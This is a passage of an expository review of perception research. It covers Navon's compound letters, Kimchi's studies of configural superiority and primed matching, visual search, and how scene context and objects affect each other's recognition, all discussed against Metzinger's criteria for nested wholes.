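The last result is hard to reconcile with a strict order of processing. If people had to finish with the large figure before starting on the small ones, a small C within a figure should take longer to identify than a small C alone. Navon and Norman designed their figures so that the two levels could not conflict, which may be why there was no delay. In Navon's fourth experiment, people did find it harder to compare clusters within a pattern than clusters shown alone.

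Navon had anticipated the sensory explanation. He argued that if absolute size mattered, people should have done worse with smaller figures, and they did not. He admitted that relative size might still explain the results, because the large letter was always larger than the small ones in the same figure. He suggested testing this by placing two nine-square patterns side by side, one four times the size of the other. A single cluster in the larger pattern would then be larger than the whole smaller pattern, so people should perceive that cluster first if size determines the order.

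Differences in spatial frequency also leave some findings unexplained. One example Kimchi gives is the effect of meaning. If the global advantage depended only on how fast the visual system processes coarse and fine detail, it should not matter whether a small form is a familiar object. She and Marlene Behrmann also studied two people with integrative visual agnosia, a condition in which brain damage makes it hard to combine the parts of an object. Both had normal sensitivity to low and high frequencies but had trouble perceiving the large shape in compound figures. Sensitivity to low frequencies is therefore not enough for perceiving the global level, though sensory processing may still contribute to the advantage in people without brain damage.

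Jeff Miller challenged the perceptual explanation in 1981. He asked people to search for a target letter at both levels, and found that the small letters had a large effect on response times even when the large letter was itself the target. If the global level were always available first, the large letter should have been enough for a response, and the small letters should not have mattered much. Miller concluded that information from both levels becomes available at the same time and that the global level has priority only when people decide how to respond. Boer and Keuss came to a similar conclusion after finding that accuracy at first grew with response time at about the same rate for both levels.

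Navon replied in *Do attention and decision follow perception?* (1981) that global precedence is compatible with an effect of targets at both levels, and he doubted that attention and decision begin only once perception has finished. He conceded that perceptual precedence was one of the most reasonable explanations of one-way interference but not the only one, and he questioned how much interference could tell us about precedence at all. According to Kimchi, he also suggested that year that the visual system might process both levels at once, but the global level faster. If so, effects of the small letters on response times are less surprising.

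Other experiments make a purely late source unlikely. Hughes and colleagues minimized distraction from the large letter and found that people still took longer to identify the small ones. The size of this delay depended on the figures' brightness, which Kimchi reports as evidence for an early perceptual contribution. Paquet and Merikle found that people processed the large shape of an unattended figure, at least enough to categorize it, whether they were judging the large shape or the small ones in the attended figure.

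Kimchi connects the global advantage with perceptual organization. On this account, the visual system groups many small elements quickly and with little effort, so the large shape is available before the individual elements. With a few large elements, it separates the elements first and groups them later. This would explain why Yovel and colleagues could remove the advantage by using fewer, larger letters, and why agnosia can impair perception of the large shape without affecting sensitivity to low frequencies. The main evidence comes from priming experiments, in which people see one figure briefly and then respond to others.

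The source of the advantage is still in dispute, but some of the theories are compatible. Shulman and Wilson found that people detect low frequencies better when attending to the large level and high frequencies better when attending to the small level. Later processes can also enlarge a difference that starts in perception, as Miller and Navon argued in 2002. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence because it allows for effects of both brightness and attention.

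### Whether the small letters are parts

Even if people perceive the large letter first, this may not mean that they perceive a whole before its parts. The parts of an H are its strokes, and Navon never measured how fast people perceive a stroke. Kimchi grants that Navon did not intend the small letters to be parts of the large one. He treated them as units at a lower level of the pattern, more local because of their place in the hierarchy. But his hypothesis also concerns real scenes, where the lower-level units often are parts of the larger ones.

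Kimchi illustrates the difference with the bridge from Calvino's dialogue. The eyes and nose are parts of a face, whereas the stones of the bridge are only the material of its arch. The small S's in a large H are more like the stones.

Pomerantz made a related distinction between patterns whose overall shape depends only on the positions of their elements, such as a large H made of small S's, and patterns whose shape also depends on what the elements are. For example, four L-shaped corners can form a square, but the square disappears if we rotate each corner in place. Pomerantz argued that Navon's small letters are mere placeholders. In the paper's abstract, Pomerantz went further and called the first type of pattern apparently irrelevant to the broader questions of Gestalt psychology.

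Kimchi and Palmer supported the objection with experiments on similarity. In one, people saw a pattern made of smaller shapes and chose which of two enlarged versions was more like it. The first version enlarged both the overall shape and its elements. The second enlarged only the overall shape and filled it with more elements of the original size and spacing. People chose the first when the original had a few large elements, but when it had many small ones they chose the second, much as we would expect a larger piece of cloth to have the same weave.

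People switched choices at about seven elements, give or take two, and Kimchi later found the same range in children as young as three. Even the balanced H that Yovel and colleagues used has eleven small letters, which is above that range. So in most studies of compound letters, people may perceive the small letters as a texture.

If they do, someone who identifies the large H faster may be showing only that a shape is easier to identify than a piece of texture. The visual system seems to separate textured regions early, using the properties of their elements. Kimchi points out that it might therefore register some properties of the small letters before the large one, the reverse of Navon's order, although these properties don't affect how fast people identify the large letter.

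Navon replied that people may perceive small elements as texture because the global level comes first. But then it is hard to explain why people perceive a few large elements as parts rather than texture.

Two later findings weaken the objection. First, Kimchi's priming experiments showed that people who look longer at a many-element pattern come to perceive its elements individually, even when the task does not require it. So people may see the small letters as texture at first and still come to see them as individual letters.

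The second comes from *What does a compound letter tell the psychologist's mind?* (2003), Navon's later defense of the method. The small letters in an ordinary compound letter are all identical, which might help them merge into a texture and give the large letter an unfair advantage. Navon varied the elements within a figure in seven experiments and found no sign that identical elements favor the global level.

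This answers the objection that the advantage is an artifact of repetition. It does not make the small letters parts of the H, since a mixture of small letters would still form the same strokes. Navon's later position is more modest. According to Kimchi, he describes the small letters as constituents of a well-grouped cluster, and the advantage as an advantage of the cluster over its constituents. He also distinguishes three tendencies that compound letters can test, only one of which is global precedence within an object, and argues that the known findings fit at least one of the three.

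Navon and Kimchi also disagree about size. Navon holds that a whole is necessarily larger than its parts, so an advantage for larger things does not count against his hypothesis. Kimchi replies that size is not what makes wholes interesting. The squareness of a square depends on how its four lines are related, and it would be odd to say that squareness differs from a line mainly in being bigger. Compound letters cannot settle this disagreement, because a large H differs from a small one in size and level but has the same kind of shape.

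### Compound letters as a measure of individuals

Many researchers have used compound letters to classify people, including those with autism, anxiety or schizophrenia, as more "global" or more "local". For this to work, people who show a larger global advantage than others today should also show a larger one next week. A global advantage in the average person is not enough to establish this.

Schweigkofler, Stuit and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Navon*, found that some studies calculate the bias by comparing the two levels on figures with the same letter at both, some on conflicting figures, and some on all figures together. For Navon's own students, the first method gives an advantage of 110 milliseconds and the second 187. Schweigkofler and colleagues argue that the first is the cleaner measure of precedence. They measure interference by subtracting the effect of the small letters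 from the effect of the large one, which gives 83 − 6 = 77 milliseconds for Navon's students. In data from thousands of participants, precedence and interference did not correlate, so a person with a large global advantage need not have strong interference from the large letter.

In a second study with the same main title, Schweigkofler, Stuit and colleagues (2026) tested 75 people online twice, about a week apart. The participants identified the large or small letters in figures made of H's and T's, which appeared for 100 milliseconds. They also did two versions of a task based on Kimchi and Palmer's, in which they chose which of two figures was more like a third. Individuals' scores on the letter task were not stable from one week to the next, but two measures from the other tasks were. Scores on the letter task also did not correlate with scores on the other tasks.

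The letters in this study were 8 degrees tall, about the size at which some earlier studies found the advantage fading, and each person did only 48 trials per level in a session. More trials or smaller letters might give better results, but Schweigkofler and colleagues note that two earlier studies also found several measures from the letter task unreliable.

The scoring method may also affect reliability. *Navon's classical paradigm concerning local and global processing relates systematically to visual object classification performance* reports better reliability when researchers divide each difference by the spread of the person's response times. Schweigkofler and colleagues are not convinced this is an improvement, because two people with identical averages would then get different scores if one responded less consistently.

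The effect can be reliable in groups even when individuals' scores are unstable, because if nearly everyone is slower when the large letter conflicts with the small ones, most of the remaining differences between people may be noise. But group averages also vary. In *Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations*, sixty people identified small letters about 117 milliseconds faster than large ones on conflicting figures. A local bias in one group is therefore hard to interpret unless a comparison group has seen the same display.

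It is also doubtful that the task measures a general ability to perceive wholes. To study people who have trouble recognizing faces, researchers sometimes use it alongside composite faces, which combine the top half of one face with the bottom half of another. *Navon letters and composite faces* fitted a model of response times to both tasks and found that the tasks depend on separate processes. A person's score with compound letters might therefore be a poor guide to how they perceive faces.

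### Compound letters and the four marks

Compound letters provide good evidence that people represent two levels of a figure. The students in the third experiment could identify either level with few errors. Yovel and colleagues also cite studies of patients who draw only the large figure after damage to the left hemisphere, or only the small figures after damage to the right. This evidence only partly supports the mark of enclosed levels, because the small letters are not parts of the large one.

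The evidence for mutual dependence is weaker, since in Navon's experiments the large letter influenced the small ones but almost never the reverse. Influence in both directions is more common in the exceptions to this pattern, such as Paquet and Merikle's longer exposures. Even then, the interference may be between two possible answers, whereas Metzinger's idea requires the contents themselves to depend on each other. If the small S and the large H require different keys, the conflict could delay a response without changing how either letter looks.

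The evidence better supports the third mark, that parts survive within the whole. People who were asked about the small letters could identify them after only 40 milliseconds, despite the large letter around them. Most of the students in the second experiment did not notice the small letters, but they had no reason to look for them.

Compound letters provide no evidence for the fourth mark, reorganization of the whole after a local change. Navon needed two levels that could vary independently, so if we replace one small S with a small T, the large H stays the same.

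## Discrimination, priming and visual search: how wholes change the perception of parts

A triangle is a better test of nesting than a compound letter because its sides really are its parts, and turning one the other way destroys the triangle. Experimenters can use figures like this to test whether people perceive a line differently when it belongs to a larger shape.

### Configural superiority

In 1977, Pomerantz, Sager and Stoever showed people four items at the corners of an imaginary square and asked them to locate the one that differed from the other three, which were identical. In one condition each item was a single diagonal line, and the odd one leaned the other way. In another condition the experimenters added the same right angle to all four diagonals. A diagonal that joined the two free ends of the right angle formed a triangle, and a diagonal that ran out from the angle's corner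 formed an arrow. According to Kimchi, people located the odd item much faster among triangles and arrows than among single lines, a result called the configural superiority effect.

The right angles carried no information, since every item had the same one. If a perceiver compared two items line by line and added up the differences, the right angles would add nothing to the total. But they would add error if the visual system registers each line with some random error. With three lines per item instead of one, and independent errors of equal size, the typical error in the total grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, while the true difference stays the same. This perceiver should do worse with triangles and arrows than with the diagonals alone, or equally well if able to ignore the right angles.

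People do better, so they must be using something that the separate lines lack. Closure is the obvious candidate, since a triangle encloses a space and an arrow does not. Kimchi and Bloch (1998) describe another example from the same study, in which people could tell ( ) from ( ( more easily than ) from (, although the added parenthesis was the same in both cases.

In 1974, Weisstein and Harris briefly flashed one of four diagonal lines and found that people identified it more accurately when the lines around it suggested a solid object than when they formed a flatter pattern. *Global and local processing by 3- and 4-month-old infants* (Ghim and Eimas, 1988) cites several studies in which context also helped infants as young as 3 months distinguish lines, so the benefit does not depend on knowing the names of shapes or following instructions.

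However, adding different lines makes the same diagonals harder to tell apart, so the effect depends on which whole the lines form. Open and closed figures may simply be easier to distinguish than left-leaning and right-leaning lines, just as red and green are easier to distinguish than two shades of green. If so, the result would be weak evidence about wholes and parts in general.

### Squares, diamonds, pluses and X's

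*The role of wholistic/configural properties versus global properties in visual form perception* (Kimchi, 1994) dealt with this problem by using parts whose discriminability was known: a horizontal line, a vertical line and two oblique lines. People found it harder to tell the two oblique lines apart than any other pair. When they sorted the four lines into two groups, they were fastest and most accurate with the horizontal and vertical lines in one group and the obliques in the other.

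Kimchi then combined lines like these into four figures. Horizontal and vertical lines formed a square and a plus, and oblique lines formed a diamond and an X. If people relied on the lines, they should easily tell the square from the diamond, whose lines differ in orientation, and have more trouble telling the diamond from the X, whose lines have the same orientations. They should also find it easiest to group the square with the plus and the diamond with the X.

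The results were the opposite:

| Pair | Orientation of lines | Holistic property | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square and diamond | Different | Same (closed) | Hard |
| Plus and X | Different | Same (intersecting) | Hard |
| Square and plus | Same | Different | Easy |
| Square and X | Different | Different | Equally easy |

The figures were easiest to sort with the two closed ones in one group and the two intersecting ones in the other. When two figures already differed in closure, a difference in their lines gave no additional benefit.

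A square and a diamond might be hard to tell apart simply because one is a rotated copy of the other. Kimchi and Bloch tested this by combining four curved lines into figures that shared a holistic property but were not rotations of each other. The pattern of results was similar, so rotation does not explain the difficulty.

The lines remained usable when they were part of a figure. Line orientation was the second easiest basis for sorting, and people could use it when closure and intersection did not help, although they then took reliably longer. This matters for the third mark of nesting, because a perceiver who had kept only the closure of the square and discarded its sides could not have sorted by orientation.

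Pomerantz and Pristach reasoned in 1989 that if line segments form a configuration, people doing a sorting task should find it easy to spread attention over them and hard to attend to just one. They found that this test can miss a holistic property when the property does not help people choose the correct response. If each response key is assigned to both closed and open figures, for instance, noticing closure does not help anyone choose a key. A null result may therefore come from the way the experimenter assigned the keys.

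### Global properties and holistic properties

In 1992, Kimchi proposed distinguishing global properties from holistic ones, which researchers often confuse. A property is global because of its level, so the shape of a large H is global relative to the shapes of the small letters in it. A property is holistic because it depends on relations between parts. A holistic property such as closure can also occur at the local level, since a small triangle within a compound figure is just as closed as a large one.

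The fifth of Kimchi's 1994 experiments tested whether the distinction matters for performance. It used compound figures that varied at each level in either closure or line orientation. Each of the four possible pairings of global and local property gave a set of four figures. In one set, the large shapes were open or closed and their small elements were lines of different orientations. People sorted each set by the global property in one task and by the local property in another.

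People sorted faster by the global level when the small elements differed in orientation, but not when they differed in closure. This was true whether the large shapes differed in closure or in orientation. The elements were equally small relative to the whole in all four sets, so relative size alone cannot explain the result.

Han, Humphreys and Chen obtained a weaker version of this result in 1999, using large arrows and triangles made of small ones. People showed a global advantage when judging either orientation or closure, but it was much smaller for closure. When they had to watch both levels at once, the advantage remained only for orientation. It also returned at full strength when people judged the orientation of lines within closed shapes. Closure therefore reduces the advantage only when people use it for the task.

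These experiments suggest that a global advantage in Navon's method may partly reflect the kind of difference people have to detect at the local level. A study that finds no such advantage may still have found that people perceive wholes among the small elements. Researchers interested in holistic perception therefore have reason to study relations between parts at whatever level they occur.

### Wholes that hide their parts

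In a visual search task, people look for a target among other items, called distractors. If *n* is the number of items, the response time usually follows a straight line:

response time = *a* + *s* × *n*

The slope *s* is the extra time for each additional item. When it is close to zero, the target seems to pop out of the display, and researchers usually infer that the visual system registers the difference early and without focused attention. A steep slope suggests that people have to direct attention to the items.

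Search experiments at first supported the view that perception starts with simple features. A tilted T pops out among upright T's, but an upright L among them does not, although its two lines meet in a different way. Anne Treisman explained such results with her feature-integration theory, in which the visual system first registers properties like orientation and color, and attention then joins them into objects.

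Rensink and Enns challenged this theory in 1995 with figures from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line has a pair of short wings at each end. Wings that point outward make the whole figure longer than wings that fold back over the line. When the target had the same central line as the distractors but a different overall length, it popped out. When the target's central line differed in length but its overall length did not, people had difficulty finding it.

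A difference in line length pops out when the lines appear alone, but the wings made it hard to find. Similarly, a group of diagonal lines stands out clearly from a field of vertical ones, but a group of X's stands out less from a field of pluses, even though their lines differ by the same angle. As in Kimchi's sorting experiment, the shared intersection seems to matter more than the difference between the lines.

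These results complicate the third mark, Metzinger's requirement that integration not delete the parts. In these displays the parts survive in the sense that people can find them with effort, but they are harder to find than they would be alone.

### How primed matching works

Sorting and discrimination tasks end with a decision, and people may base it on a late stage of processing. Primed matching is a way to look at earlier stages. The procedure in Kimchi (2000), in *The perceptual organization of visual objects*, went as follows:

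1. A dot appears in the center of the screen for 250 milliseconds, followed by a blank interval of the same length.
2. A figure called the prime appears for 40, 90, 190 or 390 milliseconds.
3. Two test figures replace it, and the participant presses a key to say whether they are the same as each other.

Participants do not have to judge the prime, but they respond "same" faster when the test figures resemble whatever the visual system has extracted from it. If the prime is a large square made of circles, a test pair of large squares made of small squares shares its configuration, and a test pair of large diamonds made of circles shares its elements. An experimenter can vary how long the prime is shown to find out which resemblance matters early and which matters later.

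Some test pairs are easier to match than others whatever comes before them, so the experimenter also measures responses after a neutral prime, such as an X. Kimchi defines the priming score as

priming = (*E* − *C*) after the prime − (*E* − *C*) after the neutral prime

where *E* is the response time to test figures that share the prime's elements, and *C* is the response time to test figures that share its configuration. Suppose that after a certain prime *E* is 640 milliseconds and *C* is 600, and that after the neutral prime they are 620 and 610. The score is 40 − 10 = 30 milliseconds. A positive score means that the configuration had the larger effect, and a negative score means that the elements did.

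Because the score is a difference, it cannot separate how much the prime speeds responses from how much it slows them. Test figures that share the prime's configuration have different elements, so the matching configuration can speed people up while the mismatched elements can slow them down. Experimenters can measure the two effects separately by comparing each type of test pair with its own neutral baseline.

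### Few large elements and many small ones

Kimchi (1998), in *Uniform Connectedness and Grouping in the Perceptual Organization of Hierarchical Patterns*, applied this method to compound figures with either a few large elements or many small ones. The primes lasted from 40 to 690 milliseconds. The table shows which aspect of the prime had the larger effect:

| Duration of prime | Few large elements | Many small elements |
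|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | Elements | Configuration |
| 90 ms | Elements | Configuration |
| 190 ms | Elements | Elements |
| 390 ms | No difference | Elements |
| 690 ms | No difference | No difference |

When the prime was made of many small elements, its configuration primed responses before the elements did, as Navon's hypothesis predicts. At 40 and 90 milliseconds, people were faster when the test figures shared the prime's overall shape and slower when they did not. By about 200 milliseconds, the elements primed responses more strongly than the configuration. Razpurker-Apfeld and Kimchi (2007), in *The time course of perceptual grouping*, also found early priming by the configuration of many small elements.

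When the figures had a few large elements, those elements instead dominated for the first 190 milliseconds, mainly because test figures with different elements slowed people down. Matching elements did not speed people up. Kimchi takes this as a sign that a weak representation of the configuration was already present and partly canceled the benefit of the match.

Kimchi concludes that by the longest duration both levels are equally available in both kinds of pattern. This would be good evidence for nesting, since a finished percept should contain the whole and its elements together. However, the conclusion rests on neither resemblance having a reliable effect, which would also happen if a prime simply stopped influencing the next judgment after people had looked at it for long enough. The earlier reversal with many small elements is more convincing because each level produced a measurable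 effect at some duration.

Kimchi suggests that these two orders suit a system that has to recognize objects. Many small elements close together are probably the texture of one surface, like the weave of a tablecloth, while a few large elements are more likely to be separate objects or distinct parts of one object.

### Closure and collinearity

Whether the configuration is perceived first depends on the kind of components as well as their number. In Kimchi's 2000 experiments, it could be perceived first even in figures with only four components, provided that the components were open lines.

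In the first experiment, thirty-six students saw a diamond or a cross as a prime. Each was made of four lines about 1.5 centimeters long, which touched in one condition and were about 3 or 10 millimeters apart in the other two. After a diamond, the test figures might be two diamonds or two X's, which have the same lines as the diamond in a different arrangement. If people perceive the lines before the whole shape, the diamond should have primed both pairs.

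Across both kinds of prime, people responded faster than baseline to test figures with the same shape as the prime, by 29 milliseconds when the prime's lines touched, 23 when the gaps between them were small and 20 when the gaps were large. They responded more slowly to test figures with the same lines in a different shape, by 29 milliseconds when the prime's lines touched and 22 with small gaps. With large gaps, the delay was only 5 milliseconds and not reliable. People took longer to match two X's after seeing a diamond made from the same oblique lines. When the gaps were small or absent, this delay occurred even after a prime of only 40 milliseconds.

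This design favored the configuration in some ways. All the test figures were connected shapes, and the diamonds resembled the prime in two respects while the X's resembled it in one. Kimchi therefore ran a second experiment with twenty students, in which the prime was a square made of four separate corners. One test pair had the same shape but different components, and the other had the same corners rearranged into crosses. Shape still mattered more than the components. Keeping the shape made responses about 20 milliseconds faster, while rearranging the corners made them 50 milliseconds slower with small gaps and 45 milliseconds slower with large ones.

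The third experiment used four outlined circles instead of four corners, and the components now dominated. Responses were 28 or 22 milliseconds slower than the baseline, depending on the gaps, when the test figures kept the square layout but replaced the circles with small squares. The visual system apparently treats a circle as a unit of its own because it is already closed, whereas open corners can join to form a larger closed shape.

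The configuration of four lines separated by gaps was available as early as that of connected lines. On Palmer and Rock's account of uniform connectedness, the separate lines should have started out as four units and been grouped later. Kimchi gives more weight to closure and to collinearity, the alignment of separate lines along one straight path.

Kimchi argues that blurring does not explain these results. At a coarse enough scale, blurring removes the gaps and makes four corners look like a square, but it should also make gaps of the same size matter equally in every figure. Instead, larger gaps weakened the priming in the first experiment and not in the second. This evidence is weaker than a test with filtered images would be, because it compares two groups of students who saw different figures. The circles are another reason to doubt the blurring explanation, since they were the same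 size as the corners and had the same gaps, yet their square layout did not dominate.

Past experience also affects grouping. Kimchi and Hadad (2002), in *Influence of Past Experience on Perceptual Grouping*, used upright and upside-down letters as primes. An upright letter primed its configuration within 40 milliseconds, even when its lines were disconnected. An upside-down letter did so that quickly only when its lines were connected, and took longer when they were disconnected. Both orientations have the same lines and gaps, so the difference must come from familiarity with the whole letter.

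### Search from age five to adulthood

Grouping many small elements and grouping a few large ones might develop at different rates if they are different processes. Kimchi, Hadad and colleagues (2005), in *Microgenesis and Ontogenesis of Perceptual Organization*, tested this with four groups of twenty people, with average ages of about 5, 10, 14 and 23. Participants searched for a diamond among squares on a screen showing two, six or ten patterns. The diamond was either a large shape or a set of small ones, and each pattern had four large elements or sixteen small ones. The children did the task in short sessions on separate days, with a story about a character who moved closer to a goal as they progressed.

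When the diamond was present, searches for a large diamond made of many elements and for the elements of a few-element pattern had slopes of practically zero at every age. The other two kinds of search had steep slopes that fell significantly between the ages of 5 and 10 and changed little afterwards.

On trials without a target, each additional pattern in a many-element display added 115 milliseconds to the five-year-olds' search time when they were looking for small diamonds and 50 when they were looking for a large one. For adults, the increases were 63 and 7 milliseconds. In few-element displays, the large diamond was harder to rule out. The increases for small and large diamonds were 39 and 63 milliseconds for the five-year-olds, and 15 and 23 for the adults. Kimchi and colleagues consider these slopes less reliable than those from trials with a target, because people differ in how long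 they look before giving up.

A second experiment, a sorting task with seventy-two new participants, showed the same division. At all ages, the large shape interfered more with judgments of the elements when there were many elements, and the elements interfered more with judgments of the large shape when there were few. Figures with few elements can therefore easily produce local-to-global interference, which Navon's students hardly showed.

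The early maturity of the two easy processes may depend on the task. In a 2009 primed-matching study, Scherf and colleagues found that children's ability to extract the large shape from a brief many-element prime kept improving through adolescence. Five-year-olds may group small elements well enough to find a diamond that stays on the screen, but not within 40 milliseconds. Different types of grouping also emerge at different ages in infancy. Razpurker-Apfeld and Kimchi cite evidence that newborns group elements by lightness, but that infants do not group them by shape until about 7 months.

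### Reverse hierarchy theory and the order of awareness

None of these experiments asked people what they were aware of first. The vision scientists Shaul Hochstein and Merav Ahissar proposed an answer in 2002, called reverse hierarchy theory. As Kimchi describes it, fast processing outside awareness goes from components to configurations, while conscious, attentive processing starts with configurations and moves down to the details if the task requires them. On this account, someone who opens the kitchen door would be conscious of a kitchen before she was conscious of the cup's handle, although her visual system had registered the handle's edges before it identified the kitchen.

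The theory offers an answer to Polo's point that without stones there is no arch. Even if the visual system must process the components first, people could become aware of the whole before its components.

The theory could explain why most of Navon's students missed the small letters while they were listening for a sound. Patterns with few elements are harder for it to explain. Finding a large diamond made of four elements takes more effort than finding the elements, although the diamond is the higher level. A defender could reply that each large element is itself an object and that attention starts with objects. That may be correct, but the theory then needs a way to determine which units count as high-level before the experiment. A direct test would also have to measure awareness of both levels at several exposure times, because response times to later figures do not measure awareness.

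Kimchi's square of four corners shows why priming is a poor substitute for such a measure. People see the illusory contours of a cross lying on top of the square. One of the test pairs consisted of similar crosses, which should have been easy to match if the experienced shape had acted as the prime, but this was the pair that slowed people down. Kimchi suggests that the square behind the cross dominates perception for the first few hundred milliseconds. Another possibility is that the shape that affects the next response differs from the shape people experience.

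### Dependence without a fixed order

Whether the visual system processes the components or the configuration first depends on the number of elements, whether they are open or closed, and how familiar the whole is. Kimchi concludes that no strictly sequential model fits the findings, whichever level it starts with. Nesting does not require a fixed order. If adding a right angle makes two diagonals easier to tell apart, then how well people distinguish the parts depends on the whole, whichever level the visual system processes first.

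The finding that wholes change how people perceive parts has also held up better than the finding that people perceive wholes first. The effect appears when people look for the odd item, sort figures, search displays and match shapes after a prime, and it remains after controlling for how easy the parts are to distinguish. It supports the second mark of nesting more strongly than Navon's interference does, because the right angle does not prompt a competing response.

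Unlike compound letters, these figures also provide evidence about the fourth mark. Flipping the diagonal of a triangle changes only one line but turns the whole figure into an arrow. People notice this change more readily than the same flip in a line on its own, which suggests that they register the change in the whole.

Configural superiority does not by itself establish nesting. Kimchi points out that a holistic property is emergent only as a description of the stimulus. The visual system might detect closure directly, without representing the lines that form it. That would explain why people respond quickly to triangles, but not how they can use line orientation when closure is no help. To do that, they must have kept some information about the lines, even if closure was easier to use.

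Faces may be the best case of dependence in both directions. In 2010, Amishav and Kimchi used a sorting task like the one Kimchi and Palmer used for form and texture, and controlled for how easily people could see differences in the features and in the spacing between them. With upright faces, neither the features nor their spacing dominated, and people could not attend to either one while ignoring the other.

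## Scene recognition: objects, groups of objects and places

A kitchen has more levels than a triangle or a face, from the handle of a cup up to the whole room, and it has real parts, unlike a large H made of small S's. Metzinger also gives scenes as an example of experienced wholes, which for him include the relations between objects and some implicit information about context. Experiments on scenes can therefore test his idea more directly than experiments on letters, although most scene experiments still compare only two levels at a time.

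### How quickly people grasp a scene

Someone who glimpses a photograph for a tenth of a second can usually say what kind of place it shows. Psychologists say that the viewer has grasped the scene's gist, meaning its general category and layout. *Attention in natural scenes* (2013) points out that it is circular to say people grasp gist quickly if gist is defined as whatever they take in at a glance.

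Greene and Oliva (2009), in *The Briefest of Glances*, avoided the problem by testing specific judgments, some about a global property of the scene and others about its basic category. Slides from a lecture by Aude Oliva, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, give "is the scene open?" and "is the scene a forest?" as examples. Greene and Oliva measured the exposure time people needed to be right 75 percent of the time, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. These thresholds ranged from 19 to 67 milliseconds, and performance stopped improving at about 100 milliseconds. People needed reliably less time to judge global properties than basic categories.

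A person may therefore know that a place is open before knowing that it is a beach. "Open" and "beach" both describe the whole scene, so the result does not show whether people perceive a scene before the objects in it, as global precedence would predict. *The Time Course of Natural Scene Processing Revisited* adds that a shorter exposure does not prove that the brain makes the global judgment faster or with less effort. The visual system can keep working after the picture disappears, and judging openness may require less information.

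Studies comparing scenes with objects have not always found that the scene comes first. In *Actions at a glance* (2025), people saw pictures for different lengths of time and described them freely. They described the action correctly half the time at 61 milliseconds, the object at 68 and the scene at 84, and all three differences were reliable. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (2012) used eye movements, which can reveal a choice as early as 120 milliseconds after a picture appears. People detected animals before they could tell the category of the scene. A fitting natural background began to help them only after about 160 milliseconds, roughly when scene category became available. Animals may be a special case, as faces seem to be, so the same order might not hold for other objects, such as cups.

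Whether people report the scene or its objects first probably depends in part on the task. A viewer asked whether a scene is open knows what to look for. In a free description, she might think to mention a man slicing bread before the kitchen. Reverse hierarchy theory, which holds that awareness starts with the whole scene, would need to explain both results. *Category systems for real-world scenes* (2021), a review of the field, concludes that people identify broad and basic scene categories in parallel with object categories.

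### Recognizing a place without its objects

It may seem odd that anyone could recognize a forest without first recognizing trees. Oliva and Antonio Torralba explained how this might work in 2001 with their spatial envelope model, which Loschky and Larson (2010) describe as the dominant theory of scene gist recognition. The model classifies a photograph in three steps:

1. It measures how much contrast the image has at each of several orientations and at each of several scales, from coarse to fine.
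2. It uses these measurements to estimate properties of the scene as a whole, such as its naturalness, openness and roughness.
3. It infers the category of the scene from these properties.

*The time-course of real-world scene perception* (2022) gives openness as an example. Pictures of beaches and countryside have relatively more high-contrast horizontal edges, while pictures of forests and city centers have more vertical ones. In a toy version of the model, let *h* be the contrast in horizontal edges and *v* the contrast in vertical ones:

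openness = (*h* − *v*) / (*h* + *v*)

If a picture of a beach has *h* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.2, its openness is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A picture of a forest with the two values reversed scores −0.5, so a program could tell the two apart without identifying any trees or waves. The real model combines many more measurements using principal component analysis, which finds the patterns of contrast along which the images differ most.

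Loschky and Larson explain that the model sorts scenes first into natural and man-made, then into basic categories such as forest, mountain and street. This is a hierarchy of categories rather than of parts and wholes, because a forest is a kind of natural scene, not a part of one as a table is part of a kitchen.

Fast recognition of scenes is therefore poor evidence for convolved holism. A viewer who relied only on the spatial envelope would know that she was in a forest but perceive no trees, so her experience could lack enclosed levels. People do perceive more than this, but perhaps not at first. According to *To Grasp the World at a Glance* (2021), people who see a scene for 20 to 100 milliseconds grasp its main theme but often fail to identify individual objects. The gist may then serve as a template that guides attention to the places where details matter. The review of scene categories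 reports that objects also help people make finer distinctions between scenes. For instance, an outline might be enough to recognize a room, but telling a dentist's surgery from a hairdresser's could require recognizing the chair.

### Objects that violate the scene

If a scene and its objects depend on each other, an object that does not belong should be harder to recognize. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, distinguished five relations between an object and its setting. An object blocks the view of what is behind it, usually rests on a surface, is likely to appear only in some scenes, has likely positions in those scenes, and has a familiar size relative to other objects. A sofa floating above a street would violate two of these relations, because it has no support and is unlikely in that scene.

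*Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) describes an experiment by Biederman and colleagues in which people read the name of an object, saw a scene for 150 milliseconds followed by a scrambled pattern, and said whether the object had been there. They detected objects more accurately in consistent settings. Biederman and colleagues concluded that information about the scene was available early enough to influence how people processed the object.

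However, someone who has just seen a living room may say yes to "sofa" whether or not she saw one. Researchers correct for this with a measure of sensitivity called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

Hits are the proportion of yes answers when the object is present, and false alarms are the proportion when it is absent. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose people have 80 percent hits and 30 percent false alarms for sofas in living rooms, and 70 and 20 percent for sofas in streets. Then *d*′ is about 1.37 in both settings. They see sofas equally well in both but say yes more readily in living rooms. Averaging the false alarms to 25 percent would by itself create a difference in *d*′, which would become 1.52 for living rooms and 1.20 for streets.

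Biederman and colleagues had averaged the false alarms in this way. According to Davenport, when Hollingworth and Henderson did the same in 1998, they replicated the effect of context, but it disappeared when they kept the two rates separate. They then asked people to choose which of two objects had been in the picture, where either both objects fit the scene or neither did. Context again made no difference. Hollingworth and Henderson concluded that people identify objects independently of what they know about scenes.

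### Influence in both directions

Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter revisited the question in 2004 with a different task. They pasted one prominent object into each of 28 color photographs. They might put a zebra on an African plain and a sofa in a living room, or swap the two. They kept the objects at plausible sizes and on plausible surfaces, so the only change was how likely each object was to appear in its setting. Each person saw a picture for 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled pattern, and then typed the name of the object or the setting. No object or setting appeared twice. Separate groups of twelve people named the objects, named the backgrounds, or named objects and backgrounds shown separately.

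| What people named | Consistent pairing | Inconsistent pairing | Shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| Background | 70% | 54% | 68% |

The top row shows that the setting affects how well people recognize an object. The bottom row shows that the object also affects how well they recognize the setting, which earlier studies had not tested. The zebra makes the living room harder to recognize even when people have no reason to pay attention to the zebra.

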